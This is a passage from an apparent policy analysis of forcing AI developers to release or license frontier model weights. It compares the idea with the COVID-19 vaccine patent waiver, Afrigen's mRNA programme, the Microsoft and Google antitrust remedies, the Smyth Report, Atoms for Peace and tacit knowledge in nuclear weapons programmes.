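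For five years, the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) allows a developing country to let a company use the patents needed to make COVID-19 vaccines without the owners' consent. WTO rules already allowed such compulsory licences, but mainly to supply the home market. The decision allows the company to export any share of its output to other developing countries. A government can act by emergency decree if it has no law on compulsory licensing, and the company need not try to negotiate with the patent owner first. The owner is still entitled to payment, though a government may set a lower rate for humanitarian programmes.

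The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022) notes that the decision also encouraged developing countries that could already make COVID-19 vaccines to promise not to use it. These were the countries most able to use the permission.

No country appears to have used the decision. A government that used it would have to notify the WTO, so a case would be hard to miss. WTO members also discussed extending the decision to tests and treatments but gave up in February 2024, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP*.

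Missing know-how was one obstacle. The decision covers patented ingredients and processes, but *Negotiation of new international health law on intellectual property, technology transfer* points out that the final text did not address trade secrets or technical know-how. A manufacturer allowed to use every relevant patent would still have had to work out the operating procedures, the proportions and how to test for a bad batch. The World Health Organization (WHO) had set up a voluntary pool for such knowledge in May 2020, but *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* argues that companies had no reason to join, because sharing a secret process risks exposing it.

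Timing and demand mattered too. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International estimated that a new vaccine made under the WTO decision could take two to three years to reach the market, even if things went well (quoted in IPWatchdog, *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants*, 2022). According to *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the South African company Aspen had a licence to make and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand, but its production lines stood idle because nobody ordered any. Since even a company licensed by the vaccine's owner could not find buyers, the waiver's failure is weak evidence about how much know-how alone would have helped.

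### Copying a vaccine without its maker

In June 2021 the WHO chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, as the centre of a programme to make mRNA vaccines and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to do the same. An mRNA vaccine contains a strand of genetic instructions wrapped in tiny particles of fat, or lipids. The body's cells follow the instructions to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise.

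The original budget assumed that an established manufacturer would teach Afrigen. *'Our project, your problem?'* (Herder and Benavides, 2024) reports that Moderna, Pfizer, BioNTech and CureVac all refused. Afrigen therefore copied the composition of Moderna's vaccine from public information and designed its own manufacturing process. According to Manila Bulletin's *S. African biotech firm makes Africa's first mRNA vaccine* (2022), it had a vaccine at laboratory scale by the second week of January 2022, less than seven months after the programme's launch.

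Afrigen had no help from Moderna but plenty from others. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand designed the DNA template for Afrigen's mRNA. A Canadian company sold it a machine for wrapping mRNA in lipids and could also supply a ready-made lipid mix. Afrigen's scientific director told Herder and Benavides that the machine was not hard to use, although sceptics had expected this step to be very difficult. From March 2022, the US National Institutes of Health shared its knowledge and trained Afrigen's scientists on site.

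*Moderna wouldn't share its vaccine technology* (Meyer, 2022) reported that the first batches were tiny. According to Health Policy Watch's *Has South Africa Made Moderna's Vaccine*, Afrigen still needed help with some operating procedures, lipid proportions and larger-scale production. Afrigen planned human trials for November 2022. The programme later stopped clinical development of the vaccine, which had worked in mice, rats, hamsters and monkeys.

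| Step | Date | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the programme | June 2021 | – |
| First vaccine at laboratory scale | January 2022 | Under 7 months |
| First completed transfer to another manufacturer (Biovac) | September 2024 | About 3 years 3 months |
| Certificate to make material for early human trials | May 2026 | About 4 years 11 months |

WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme* gives the date of the transfer to Biovac, a South African vaccine maker. The 2026 certificate covers only products for the first two phases of human trials, according to EIN Presswire's *Afrigen secures SAHPRA GMP certification for Africa’s first end-to-end mRNA manufacturing facility* (2026). In October 2026 Biovac was still working on larger-scale production. By then the Medicines Patent Pool, which runs the programme with the WHO, had completed four demonstrations of the technology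 for manufacturers and planned three more by the end of the year. It was also seeking €25 million to coordinate the next phase, from 2027 to 2030.

Moderna's help would probably have shortened the work after January 2022, but no one can say by how much. Falling demand for COVID-19 vaccines also gave Afrigen less reason to hurry, and the programme had to shift its attention to other diseases. Funding was uncertain too. By the time Herder and Benavides wrote, donors had promised $117 million and paid $89 million.

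Vaccine production also takes time to set up, even with a willing teacher. Biovac acquired the basic technology for a cholera vaccine from the International Vaccine Institute in South Korea. It hopes to make the whole vaccine itself by late 2028 if regulators approve, according to WSB Radio's *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production*. Semafor's *Africa’s vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) lists what African manufacturers need besides technology, including predictable buyers, trained workers and regulators' approval.

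### Running a model and training the next one

Weights work as soon as someone copies them onto suitable chips, so they are much more like a Soviet furnace than a vaccine patent. They are also easier to use than the furnace, because many companies already know how to run open models and will do it for a fee, while the workers at Tangshan had nobody to show them what to do.

A release order that covered only weights would therefore widen access quickly, but the Chinese plants suggest that the benefit would fade as the technology aged. A furnace took more than a decade to become obsolete, while a frontier model may take months. To keep up, recipients would need to train their own models, and the plants with instructors are the better comparison for that.

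There are two reasons to expect a smaller gap between taught and untaught recipients in AI than in steel. AI researchers publish papers and change employers, so a company without a teacher is far less isolated than Tangshan was. Unlike a furnace, a capable model can also help its recipient build a better one, by writing training code and answering technical questions about machine learning.

But Afrigen's experience suggests that scaling up would remain difficult. It copied a known product in a laboratory within months, then spent years on the steps towards regular production. A university can train a small language model by following published methods, but training a frontier model requires far more chips, and mistakes that cost little in a small run may cost millions of dollars in a large one. Afrigen also knew exactly what it was trying to make, whereas a company trying to get ahead of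 the frontier has no existing model to copy.

### Whether a government can compel teaching

The Soviet Union chose to teach China, its ally, and no government forced Moderna to teach anyone. China's later policy towards foreign carmakers came closer to compulsion. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) describes how China required them to transfer technology in return for access to its market, openly until it joined the WTO in 2001 and implicitly afterwards. The foreign company contributed know-how and car designs to a joint venture, and its Chinese partner contributed factories and workers.

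The transfers took years, and some of the foreign companies were reluctant to share everything. Volkswagen's venture with the Chinese company SAIC sustained more sharing in the long run, which the paper links to the venture giving more weight to future profits. A carmaker that taught its partner well could at least expect a share of the partner's earnings, whereas an AI developer ordered to release its models would be teaching its competitors and would get nothing if they succeeded.

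Documents are the easiest thing for a court to demand. An order could list the training code, the data mix, records of failed experiments and instructions for rescuing a training run that goes wrong. An inspector could compare what the developer handed over with what its own staff use. Manufacturers normally write down some of what Afrigen lacked, such as operating procedures and lipid proportions, so an order for documents would probably have saved Afrigen time.

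However, specialists in both weapons design and vaccine making leave out of their documents what their colleagues already know. A developer that expected such an order could also write less down, which would make it harder for rivals to obtain its know-how and for auditors to check its safety practices.

An order could require staff time instead. A court can count hours, but it cannot easily tell whether an engineer is explaining things well or is merely present. Lending staff would also slow the laboratory's own work. A hypothetical laboratory with 500 researchers that had to lend five to each of 20 recipients for a year would lose a fifth of its research staff, which would delay its next model even if the order did not reduce its revenue. The laboratory would have a strong incentive to send the people it could most easily spare, and its best researchers could resign rather than go.

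In an earlier programme for influenza vaccines, the WHO sent experts to teach one factory at a time. Martin Friede, who coordinates the WHO's vaccine research, told Herder and Benavides that the experts were mostly retired men who got tired of travelling the world to teach the same process at each site. The WHO therefore created a central hub where manufacturers could send their staff. A court could order an AI developer to hold a similar course, like Bell's transistor symposium, which would take much less of its researchers' time than separate visits.

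A stricter order would require the developer to keep helping until a recipient had trained a model of an agreed size that reached an agreed score. But a recipient might fail because its engineers were poor or it had too few chips, and it would be hard to tell whether the developer was at fault. The court could reduce this problem by asking an independent team to train the model from the developer's documents. The test would be cheap for a small model, but passing it would not show that the same documents were good enough for a frontier model.

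Letting rivals hire a developer's staff, as Du Pont hired Bayer's chemists, may be more practical than making the developer teach. A government could bar an AI developer from suing former employees who use what they learned on the job, and could cancel contracts that prevent them from joining competitors. A court could enforce this without judging how well the developer taught. Most of the benefit would go to companies that could afford the salaries, including foreign ones, unless the order limited who could hire.

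## Court and regulator orders against Microsoft and Google

The European Commission needed more than three years to get usable documents from Microsoft on acceptable terms, even though it should be easier to make a company hand over documents than to make it teach. Authorities in the United States and Europe have now ordered Google to share search data with competitors. These orders covered what competitors needed to connect to a company's main product or to build a better one of their own, but none required the company to give away the product itself.

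### Microsoft's protocols

In the late 1990s, most office workers used Windows PCs that relied on a shared computer, called a work-group server, to store files, run printers and check passwords. A competitor's server was of little use unless it could exchange messages with Windows using Microsoft's rules, called protocols. Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for information about these protocols, and when Microsoft refused, Sun complained to the European Commission in December 1998.

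On 24 March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for this refusal and partly for bundling its media player with Windows. It gave Microsoft 120 days to offer competitors complete and accurate specifications of the protocols on reasonable terms. Microsoft could keep its source code secret. A specification describes the messages that two computers exchange, so a competitor can use it to write its own program that sends and interprets them.

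Microsoft and the Commission first argued about whether the documentation was complete. Microsoft produced more than 12,000 pages, but Neil Barrett, the computer scientist the Commission appointed to check them, concluded that programmers could not build a working product from them. In January 2006 Microsoft offered to license some of its source code instead. Competitors would have had to work out the rules from the code themselves, and reading it might have exposed them to accusations of copying. That July the Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days of incomplete documentation.

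Microsoft and the Commission also argued about price. Microsoft initially wanted 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the secret information and 3.87% for the related patents. The Commission held that Microsoft could charge for innovation in the protocols but not for the advantage of connecting to Windows, and it found little innovation in most of them. In September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the main parts of the 2004 decision. A month later Microsoft agreed to provide the information for a single payment of €10,000, with an optional patent licence at 0.4% of revenue. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for its earlier prices, and the court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

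The Commission's pricing principle would help an AI developer more than it helped Microsoft. Most of a frontier model's value comes from its innovation, so a developer forced to license one under the same principle could charge a high fee.

### What Samba did with the documents

Samba is free software that lets computers running Linux and similar systems act as servers for Windows PCs. Its developers had worked out many of Microsoft's protocols by watching the messages Windows machines exchanged. This was enough for sharing files and printers, but they were still struggling to reproduce Active Directory, which Windows networks use to manage users and passwords.

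The Samba project could not accept Microsoft's original terms, which required licensees to pay a percentage of their sales and keep the documents' contents secret, because it gives away its programs and publishes their source code. A flat fee of €10,000 replaced the percentage, and in December 2007 a non-profit foundation paid it to give Samba's developers access to the documents. The developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish programs based on them. Two months later Microsoft put about 30,000 pages of protocol documentation on its website for anyone to read.

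Samba 4.0, the first version that could act as an Active Directory server, came out in December 2012. Its developers credited Microsoft's documentation and joint testing with Microsoft's engineers. Turning the documentation into a product took five years, but Samba was a small project with many volunteers, and a company with more staff might have been quicker.

The delay before 2007 probably did more damage. Microsoft already had at least 60% of the market for work-group servers when the Commission made its decision, and its share kept growing during the dispute. The competitors best able to use the documents also settled with Microsoft, Sun for nearly $2 billion nine days after the decision and Novell for $536 million that November. Prompt disclosure might not have saved their server businesses, but by late 2007 there was much less competition left to restore.

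A similar delay would be much worse with AI. Microsoft took 43 months to offer acceptable terms, while the frontier model in the earlier invented example sells for only 12 months. Its developer earns an extra $0.7 billion for each month it remains the only seller, so a penalty would have to exceed about $23 million a day to make delay unprofitable. The EU rule used against Microsoft limits daily penalties to 5% of average daily turnover. Only a company with annual sales of at least about $170 billion could face a penalty that large, and most specialist laboratories sell less than that.

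### Google's search data in the United States

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive agreements with phone makers, browser developers and other companies. These agreements brought Google more searches than its competitors. Google used the data from those searches to improve its results, which attracted more users and produced more data. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of the data.

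The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued that December, covers two kinds of data. The first comes from Google's index, its catalogue of web pages. For each page, competitors receive the address, a note of any duplicates, the dates when Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and the type of device it suits. They don't receive Google's stored copies, so they still have to visit the pages themselves.

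The second kind is the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, two systems that help Google decide which results to show. It includes records of what people searched for and how they responded to the results. Google must provide this data at least twice, but does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models.

Competitors can also buy Google's search results and show them to their own users. In the first year they may do this for at most 40% of their American searches, and the limit then falls over five years. Mehta intended this as a temporary measure while competitors improve their own search engines.

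Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a qualified competitor must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. AI companies can qualify, and Judge Mehta said that OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should have no trouble renewing their status.

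Mehta required every recipient to requalify each year. The government had wanted to investigate recipients only when they gave grounds for suspicion, but he reasoned that an audit might then come only after someone had misused the data. Recipients may not sell or pass on the data without permission, and may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product. Mehta interpreted the permitted uses to include improving recipients' algorithms.

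A committee of five experts, paid by Google, helps the government supervise Google's compliance. It can interview Google's staff and inspect its source code. The court appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, according to a status report from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). With the committee's advice, the government must then choose the privacy safeguards for user data, and Google has up to six months after that to build them.

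The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that Mehta narrowed the government's proposals so much that both kinds of data sharing may be ineffective. It says Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest competitor's. A list of addresses would help a competitor decide which pages to visit, but the competitor would still need the computers to visit and store them.

Google objects even to this much sharing, writing in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that it would endanger privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supports Google's appeal, arguing that forced sharing has no causal connection to the exclusive agreements that broke the law. Mehta answers that Google gained its data advantage partly through those agreements, and that a remedy should deprive it of what it gained.

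MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that Google asked for a pause in data sharing during the appeal because it could not reverse the disclosure if it won. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May because sharing was still months away, but left Google free to ask again.

The government has appealed too, and wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The court will hear both sides in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta expressed concern that preparations for the remedies were taking too long (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

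### Google's search data in Europe

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer competing search engines anonymised data about searches, results and clicks. The EU did not have to win a case against Google first, because the Act imposes duties on very large platforms directly.

Google's first dataset attracted little interest. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This protected privacy but removed 90% to 100% of distinct searches, including the rare ones that small search engines most need help with. The data was also about four and a half months old on average when customers received it. Like Microsoft's 12,000 pages, the dataset was large but competitors could hardly use it.

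On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision that specifies what data Google must provide. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must remove names, exact times and rare words, and make the remaining details vague enough that each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Providers of AI chatbots that search the web can apply for the data.

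| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Remedy for an antitrust violation | Standing duty for very large platforms |
| Price of data | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Use in AI | Allowed in AI products that answer a broad range of questions | Allowed for search functions, but not for training general-purpose models |
| Checks on recipients | Security standards, audits and yearly renewal | Audit before access, within six months and then yearly |
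| Duration | Six years for the judgment | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Position in early December 2026 | Appeal hearing due in January | Final prices due by January |

The European conditions favour established or well-funded companies. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation there or, if it is less than two years old, more than €50 million in investment. Google still thinks the conditions are too loose. PPC Land's *Brussels forces Google to hand rivals its search data* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that unfamiliar companies would see Europeans' private searches without adequate anonymisation.

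The Commission argues that Google keeps every incentive to innovate because it shares data rather than technology. The argument is plausible but too strong, since Google has slightly less reason to collect better data if competitors will receive some of it at cost. The argument also gives little support to ordering the release of AI models, because developers would then have to share the technology itself.

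### AI models as essential inputs

The Microsoft case suggests another way to make a developer release a model without a new law. EU courts sometimes require a dominant company to share something that competitors in a neighbouring market cannot do without. In the Microsoft case, the court asked whether the information was indispensable, whether refusing to share it threatened to eliminate effective competition, whether the refusal held back new products or technical development, and whether Microsoft had a good reason to refuse.

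Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* considers how other companies might come to depend on a general-purpose AI model. Large developers benefit from economies of scale and from network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. If these advantages let one closed model win most of the market, companies that build legal or medical software might have to use it. Its owner could then refuse them access and sell its own software instead. The risk is greatest for frontier models with a broad range of uses, because fewer companies can make them.

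Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that antitrust cases against the big technology companies came too late to restore competition, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. This is a reason to act early. Microsoft's server business fits their argument well.

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks regulators are trying to punish offences that nobody has committed. Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones, but new entrants soon displaced them. Barnett also finds that AI developers usually work with several large technology companies at once, which makes it harder for any one of those companies to shut out the others.

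The evidence in late 2026 favours Barnett's view that no model is indispensable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models, and the best open models are only months behind. A company that makes legal software can switch between them, though it may lose some quality and have to rewrite its prompts. A server maker in 2004 had to work with Windows because its customers already owned Windows PCs.

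A more recent EU ruling makes the test easier to meet in some cases. In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be illegal even if the platform is not indispensable. The rule may apply to AI developers that invite other companies to build on their models, but only if they are dominant, and even then they could refuse access for a good reason, such as security.

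American law is less helpful to companies seeking access. The Supreme Court has never endorsed a general doctrine of essential facilities, and in its 2004 *Trinko* decision it warned that forced sharing can discourage investment. The order against Google does not depend on such a doctrine because the court had already found that Google broke the law in another way. A court could also order an AI developer to share technology after finding that it broke antitrust law, but the court would need to connect the remedy to the violation.

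Even a successful claim would probably not force a developer to publish its weights. A company that makes software for lawyers can usually manage with hosted access at a fair price, so a court would have little reason to order more. Competing model developers want the weights most, but they want to compete with the model's owner in the same market rather than a neighbouring one. Zapata Sevilla also argues for a strict test, because AI is one of the few areas where the large technology companies still challenge each other's businesses, and easy access could discourage the investment needed to do so.

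The test is also most likely to be met when one model is far ahead of all the others. Sharing that model would widen access the most, but it would also be the greatest loss to the developer and the greatest help to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

Legislators could avoid the indispensability test, as they did with search data. The Digital Markets Act covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud services, but not AI models as such. If the EU added AI models, it could require access to a model without proving that it was indispensable.

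### Vetted recipients and publication

A compulsory licence for model weights could take most of its conditions from the Google orders. The government could exclude companies that threaten national security, require secure storage, ban resale and set a fee. Publication would give up all of these controls, but it would not need a committee to certify recipients or auditors to visit them. A two-person start-up could download the weights as easily as Microsoft.

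In December 2007, the Samba project needed a foundation and a confidentiality agreement to get Microsoft's protocol documentation, but from February 2008 anyone could read it on Microsoft's website. Publishing it carried little risk because a description of how servers exchange passwords and files is mainly useful for building servers. The weights of frontier AI models have many more uses, so the case for vetting recipients is stronger.

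But vetting works less well for weights than for search data. Search data goes out of date, so a recipient that breaks the rules loses something valuable when Google stops sending new data. A recipient that has a copy of a model can keep using it. The supervisor can demand that the recipient delete it and can withhold the next model, but cannot easily confirm that no copies remain.

A leak from any one licensee would have the same effect as publishing the model. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 10% with five recipients and about 33% with twenty. A government could reduce this risk by choosing fewer recipients or by making them run the model on secure computers it supervises, but both measures would reduce the access the order was meant to provide.

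Hosted access on regulated terms would be safer still. Google's duty to sell search results resembles this, since competitors can use the results without receiving the system that produces them. A similar order could require an AI developer to serve competitors at a fair price, with a limit on use that falls each year so that they have to build their own models. The developer would not have to release its model, but it would have to watch for competitors using the outputs for distillation. The EU decision addresses a similar problem in search by forbidding recipients from using the data to copy Google's results systematically.

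The choice between licensing and publication also affects how quickly an order can take effect. If an appeals court overturns a licensing order, the government can stop further sharing and order recipients to delete what they have. It can't do this with published weights, so a judge would have a strong reason to suspend a publication order until the appeal was over. In Google's case, the appeal won't be heard until thirteen months after the final judgment, and an order for one particular model could be obsolete by then.

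## Nuclear technology released by governments

In August 1945 the US government published an account of how it had built the atomic bomb, a disclosure it could not reverse. Eight years later it offered to help other countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. These cases are useful because the technology was dangerous and the government had to decide how much of it to release. They cannot show how an owner responds to compulsion, because no court forced the government to do either.

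### The Smyth Report

Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton University's physics department, wrote the official account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian help. The War Department released it for the newspapers of 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and it became a bestseller.

Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two reasons for publishing. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped direct the project, thought citizens needed some basic facts to decide what to do about atomic energy. Smyth gave this reason in his preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the report's official title. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect the remaining secrets. About 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and Groves expected endless leaks unless they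 knew what they were allowed to discuss. After publication, they could talk about anything in the report but risked prosecution under the Espionage Act if they went further. Groves had already tried a total news ban around the project's site at Hanford, and found that reporters who were told nothing learned a lot on their own.

Groves and his advisers drew up rules for what Smyth could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to be fairly harmless, meaning that competent scientists already knew it or could work it out, that it had no real bearing on making bombs, or that a group of at most fifteen people could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

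These rules let Smyth explain a lot of physics but very little of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had taken up most of the effort. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, disliked the draft chapters on the laboratory because the censors had removed so much of its real work. Wellerstein considers the emphasis on physics misleading, since the report seems to explain how to make a bomb but leaves out nearly everything a builder would need. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, von Hippel objects to the stronger charge that Smyth misinformed the public, and points out that Groves told readers the report contained only what security allowed.

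The Smyth Report could include facts that fifteen people in a college laboratory could discover within a year. This rule would give conflicting results for frontier AI models. Open models match most of them within a year, so most would meet the time limit, but fifteen people in a college laboratory could not train one. The rule worked for the Smyth Report because facts that could be discovered quickly usually took few resources to discover.

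### Effects on the Soviet bomb

Some officials opposed publication because they thought it would help the Soviet Union. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed when he read the manuscript, but Groves and Conant persuaded him to accept it. In 1947 Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission called the report a serious breach of security.

In January 1946, the Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. It distributed them widely among the scientists and engineers working on its bomb, who sometimes consulted the report when they ran into difficulties. The translators also compared the report's editions and restored a sentence that Groves had removed after the first printing, about a problem that nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Deleting the sentence probably drew more attention to the problem than leaving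 it in would have.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, thought the report was invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because it showed which approaches could succeed. A country that reads such a report can avoid spending years on methods that don't work. He still thought the Americans had been right to publish, since complete silence would have led to worse leaks.

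In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth argued that the important disclosure was the explosion at Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb was possible. Scientists in many countries already knew the basic principles, so after that any large industrial country could build one eventually. Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much other countries had gained from published information or from spies, but doubted that either had mattered much. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb quickly even though the United States had released no official information about it. Smyth was defending his own report, but the comparison is reasonable. It is imperfect because Soviet scientists by then had several years of experience with the atomic bomb.

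Michael Gordin, a historian of science, puts more weight on physical obstacles. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed it down most. Groves had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Soviet physicists had started working out the physics during the war, and Soviet spies had supplied many details of the American programme. A Shepherd Express review of Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* summarises his view that American publications gave a well-organised state a general blueprint but not enough to build a bomb.

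The report therefore probably saved the Soviet Union some time, but no one knows how much. It would have been more useful to a country that had good scientists but no spies.

An AI developer also shows that a new kind of model is possible whenever it puts one on sale. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its training methods secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model four months later. Some of the spread that follows a release order would therefore have happened without it, because competitors can see what the best models do and try to reproduce it.

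### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

In late 1952 Dwight Eisenhower, then president-elect, complained that the Smyth Report had given too much away. In December 1953 he told the United Nations that the nuclear powers should share the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States helped dozens of countries acquire research reactors, trained their scientists and declassified a large amount of research, much of it for a conference in Geneva in 1955. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian uses and to check that countries did not divert material to weapons.

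Recipients got working machines, fuel and teachers, far more than readers of the Smyth Report had received. The same combination made a large difference in China's steel plants. In return, recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes.

India's suppliers believed it broke that bargain. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but did not have to accept international inspections. The reactor started in 1960, and India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise.

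After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada quickly suspended its nuclear assistance and later ended it. India had to finish a power reactor in Rajasthan without Canadian help, and the plant began commercial operation only in 1981. The main exporting countries also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for sales. Suppliers had kept some influence because reactors need fuel, spare parts and expert advice. But by then India had enough trained people to carry on without the suppliers, so cutting off assistance slowed its nuclear programme without stopping it.

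It is harder to say whether the aid made India want a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes a disagreement about this. Steven Flank argued that India's nuclear researchers first looked for allies in agriculture and turned to the military when that failed. George Perkovich and others think the researchers wanted to build a bomb from the beginning. If Flank is right, different aid might have kept the programme peaceful, but if Perkovich is right, the reactor gave researchers who already wanted a bomb the means to build one.

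### Civilian aid and weapons programmes

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined whether civilian nuclear aid generally leads to weapons, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

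Fuhrmann attributes this to civilian and military programmes using much of the same equipment and expertise. A government that has reactors and trained physicists will expect a bomb to cost less and be more confident of success. Fuhrmann found that even assistance exporters usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, increased the likelihood of a weapons programme, and concluded that exporters should reconsider their willingness to help.

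Training seems to have mattered in South Africa's case. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes how South African scientists gained experience in Western laboratories through peaceful cooperation. The country later built a few bombs, which it dismantled before signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor disputed the study in *Correspondence* (2010), an exchange in the same journal that included a reply from Fuhrmann. Kroenig's research had linked the spread of nuclear weapons to a much narrower kind of assistance, such as help with bomb designs or with plants that make bomb material. If only that kind of assistance matters, exporters can keep training scientists and selling ordinary reactors without much risk.

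Another difficulty is that governments that want a bomb have a reason to ask for civilian aid. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb, and all 10 get civilian aid, along with 45 of the other 90. Five of the 10 then start weapons programmes that they would have started without the aid.

| | Countries | Weapons programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received aid | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| Received no aid | 45 | 0 | 0% |

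In these invented figures, aid looks dangerous even though it had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing countries that face similar threats, but they cannot directly observe a government's secret intentions when it signed an agreement.

Nicholas Miller reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that an energy programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also creates political obstacles to building one. Other governments watch a country with a nuclear industry more closely, so they are more likely to discover a secret weapons programme. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and equipment. About thirty countries generate nuclear power, and only nine have nuclear weapons.

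Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied aid agreements, many of which never led to a power station. A country with one research reactor and fifty trained physicists has gained some capability without becoming dependent on anyone.

Published weights are more like the research reactor in this respect, so Miller's reasons for optimism about nuclear energy apply better to hosted access than to an order to publish the weights.

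### Skills that documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that even a complete set of documents would not be enough to build a nuclear weapon. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. They argue that if weapons designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted one would have to repeat much of the original work.

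The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence from the American, Soviet and British bomb projects. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected designing the bomb to be easy once they had the material, and one advised a colleague not to bother joining Los Alamos. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The spy Klaus Fuchs later gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it, but took slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb in the United States.

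Neither delay is strong evidence for tacit knowledge. Gordin attributes most of the Soviet delay to uranium and industry, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing the plutonium took a massive effort. British scientists had much of the relevant experience and were still slow, which suggests that a large part of the difficulty was building and funding the factories.

Two of Dennis's examples come closer to separating the effect of skills from that of materials. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. They were trying new designs, however, which may explain the failures as much as inexperience does. In 1982, according to news reports, China gave Pakistan a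 bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb, though outsiders know too little about the programme to be sure.

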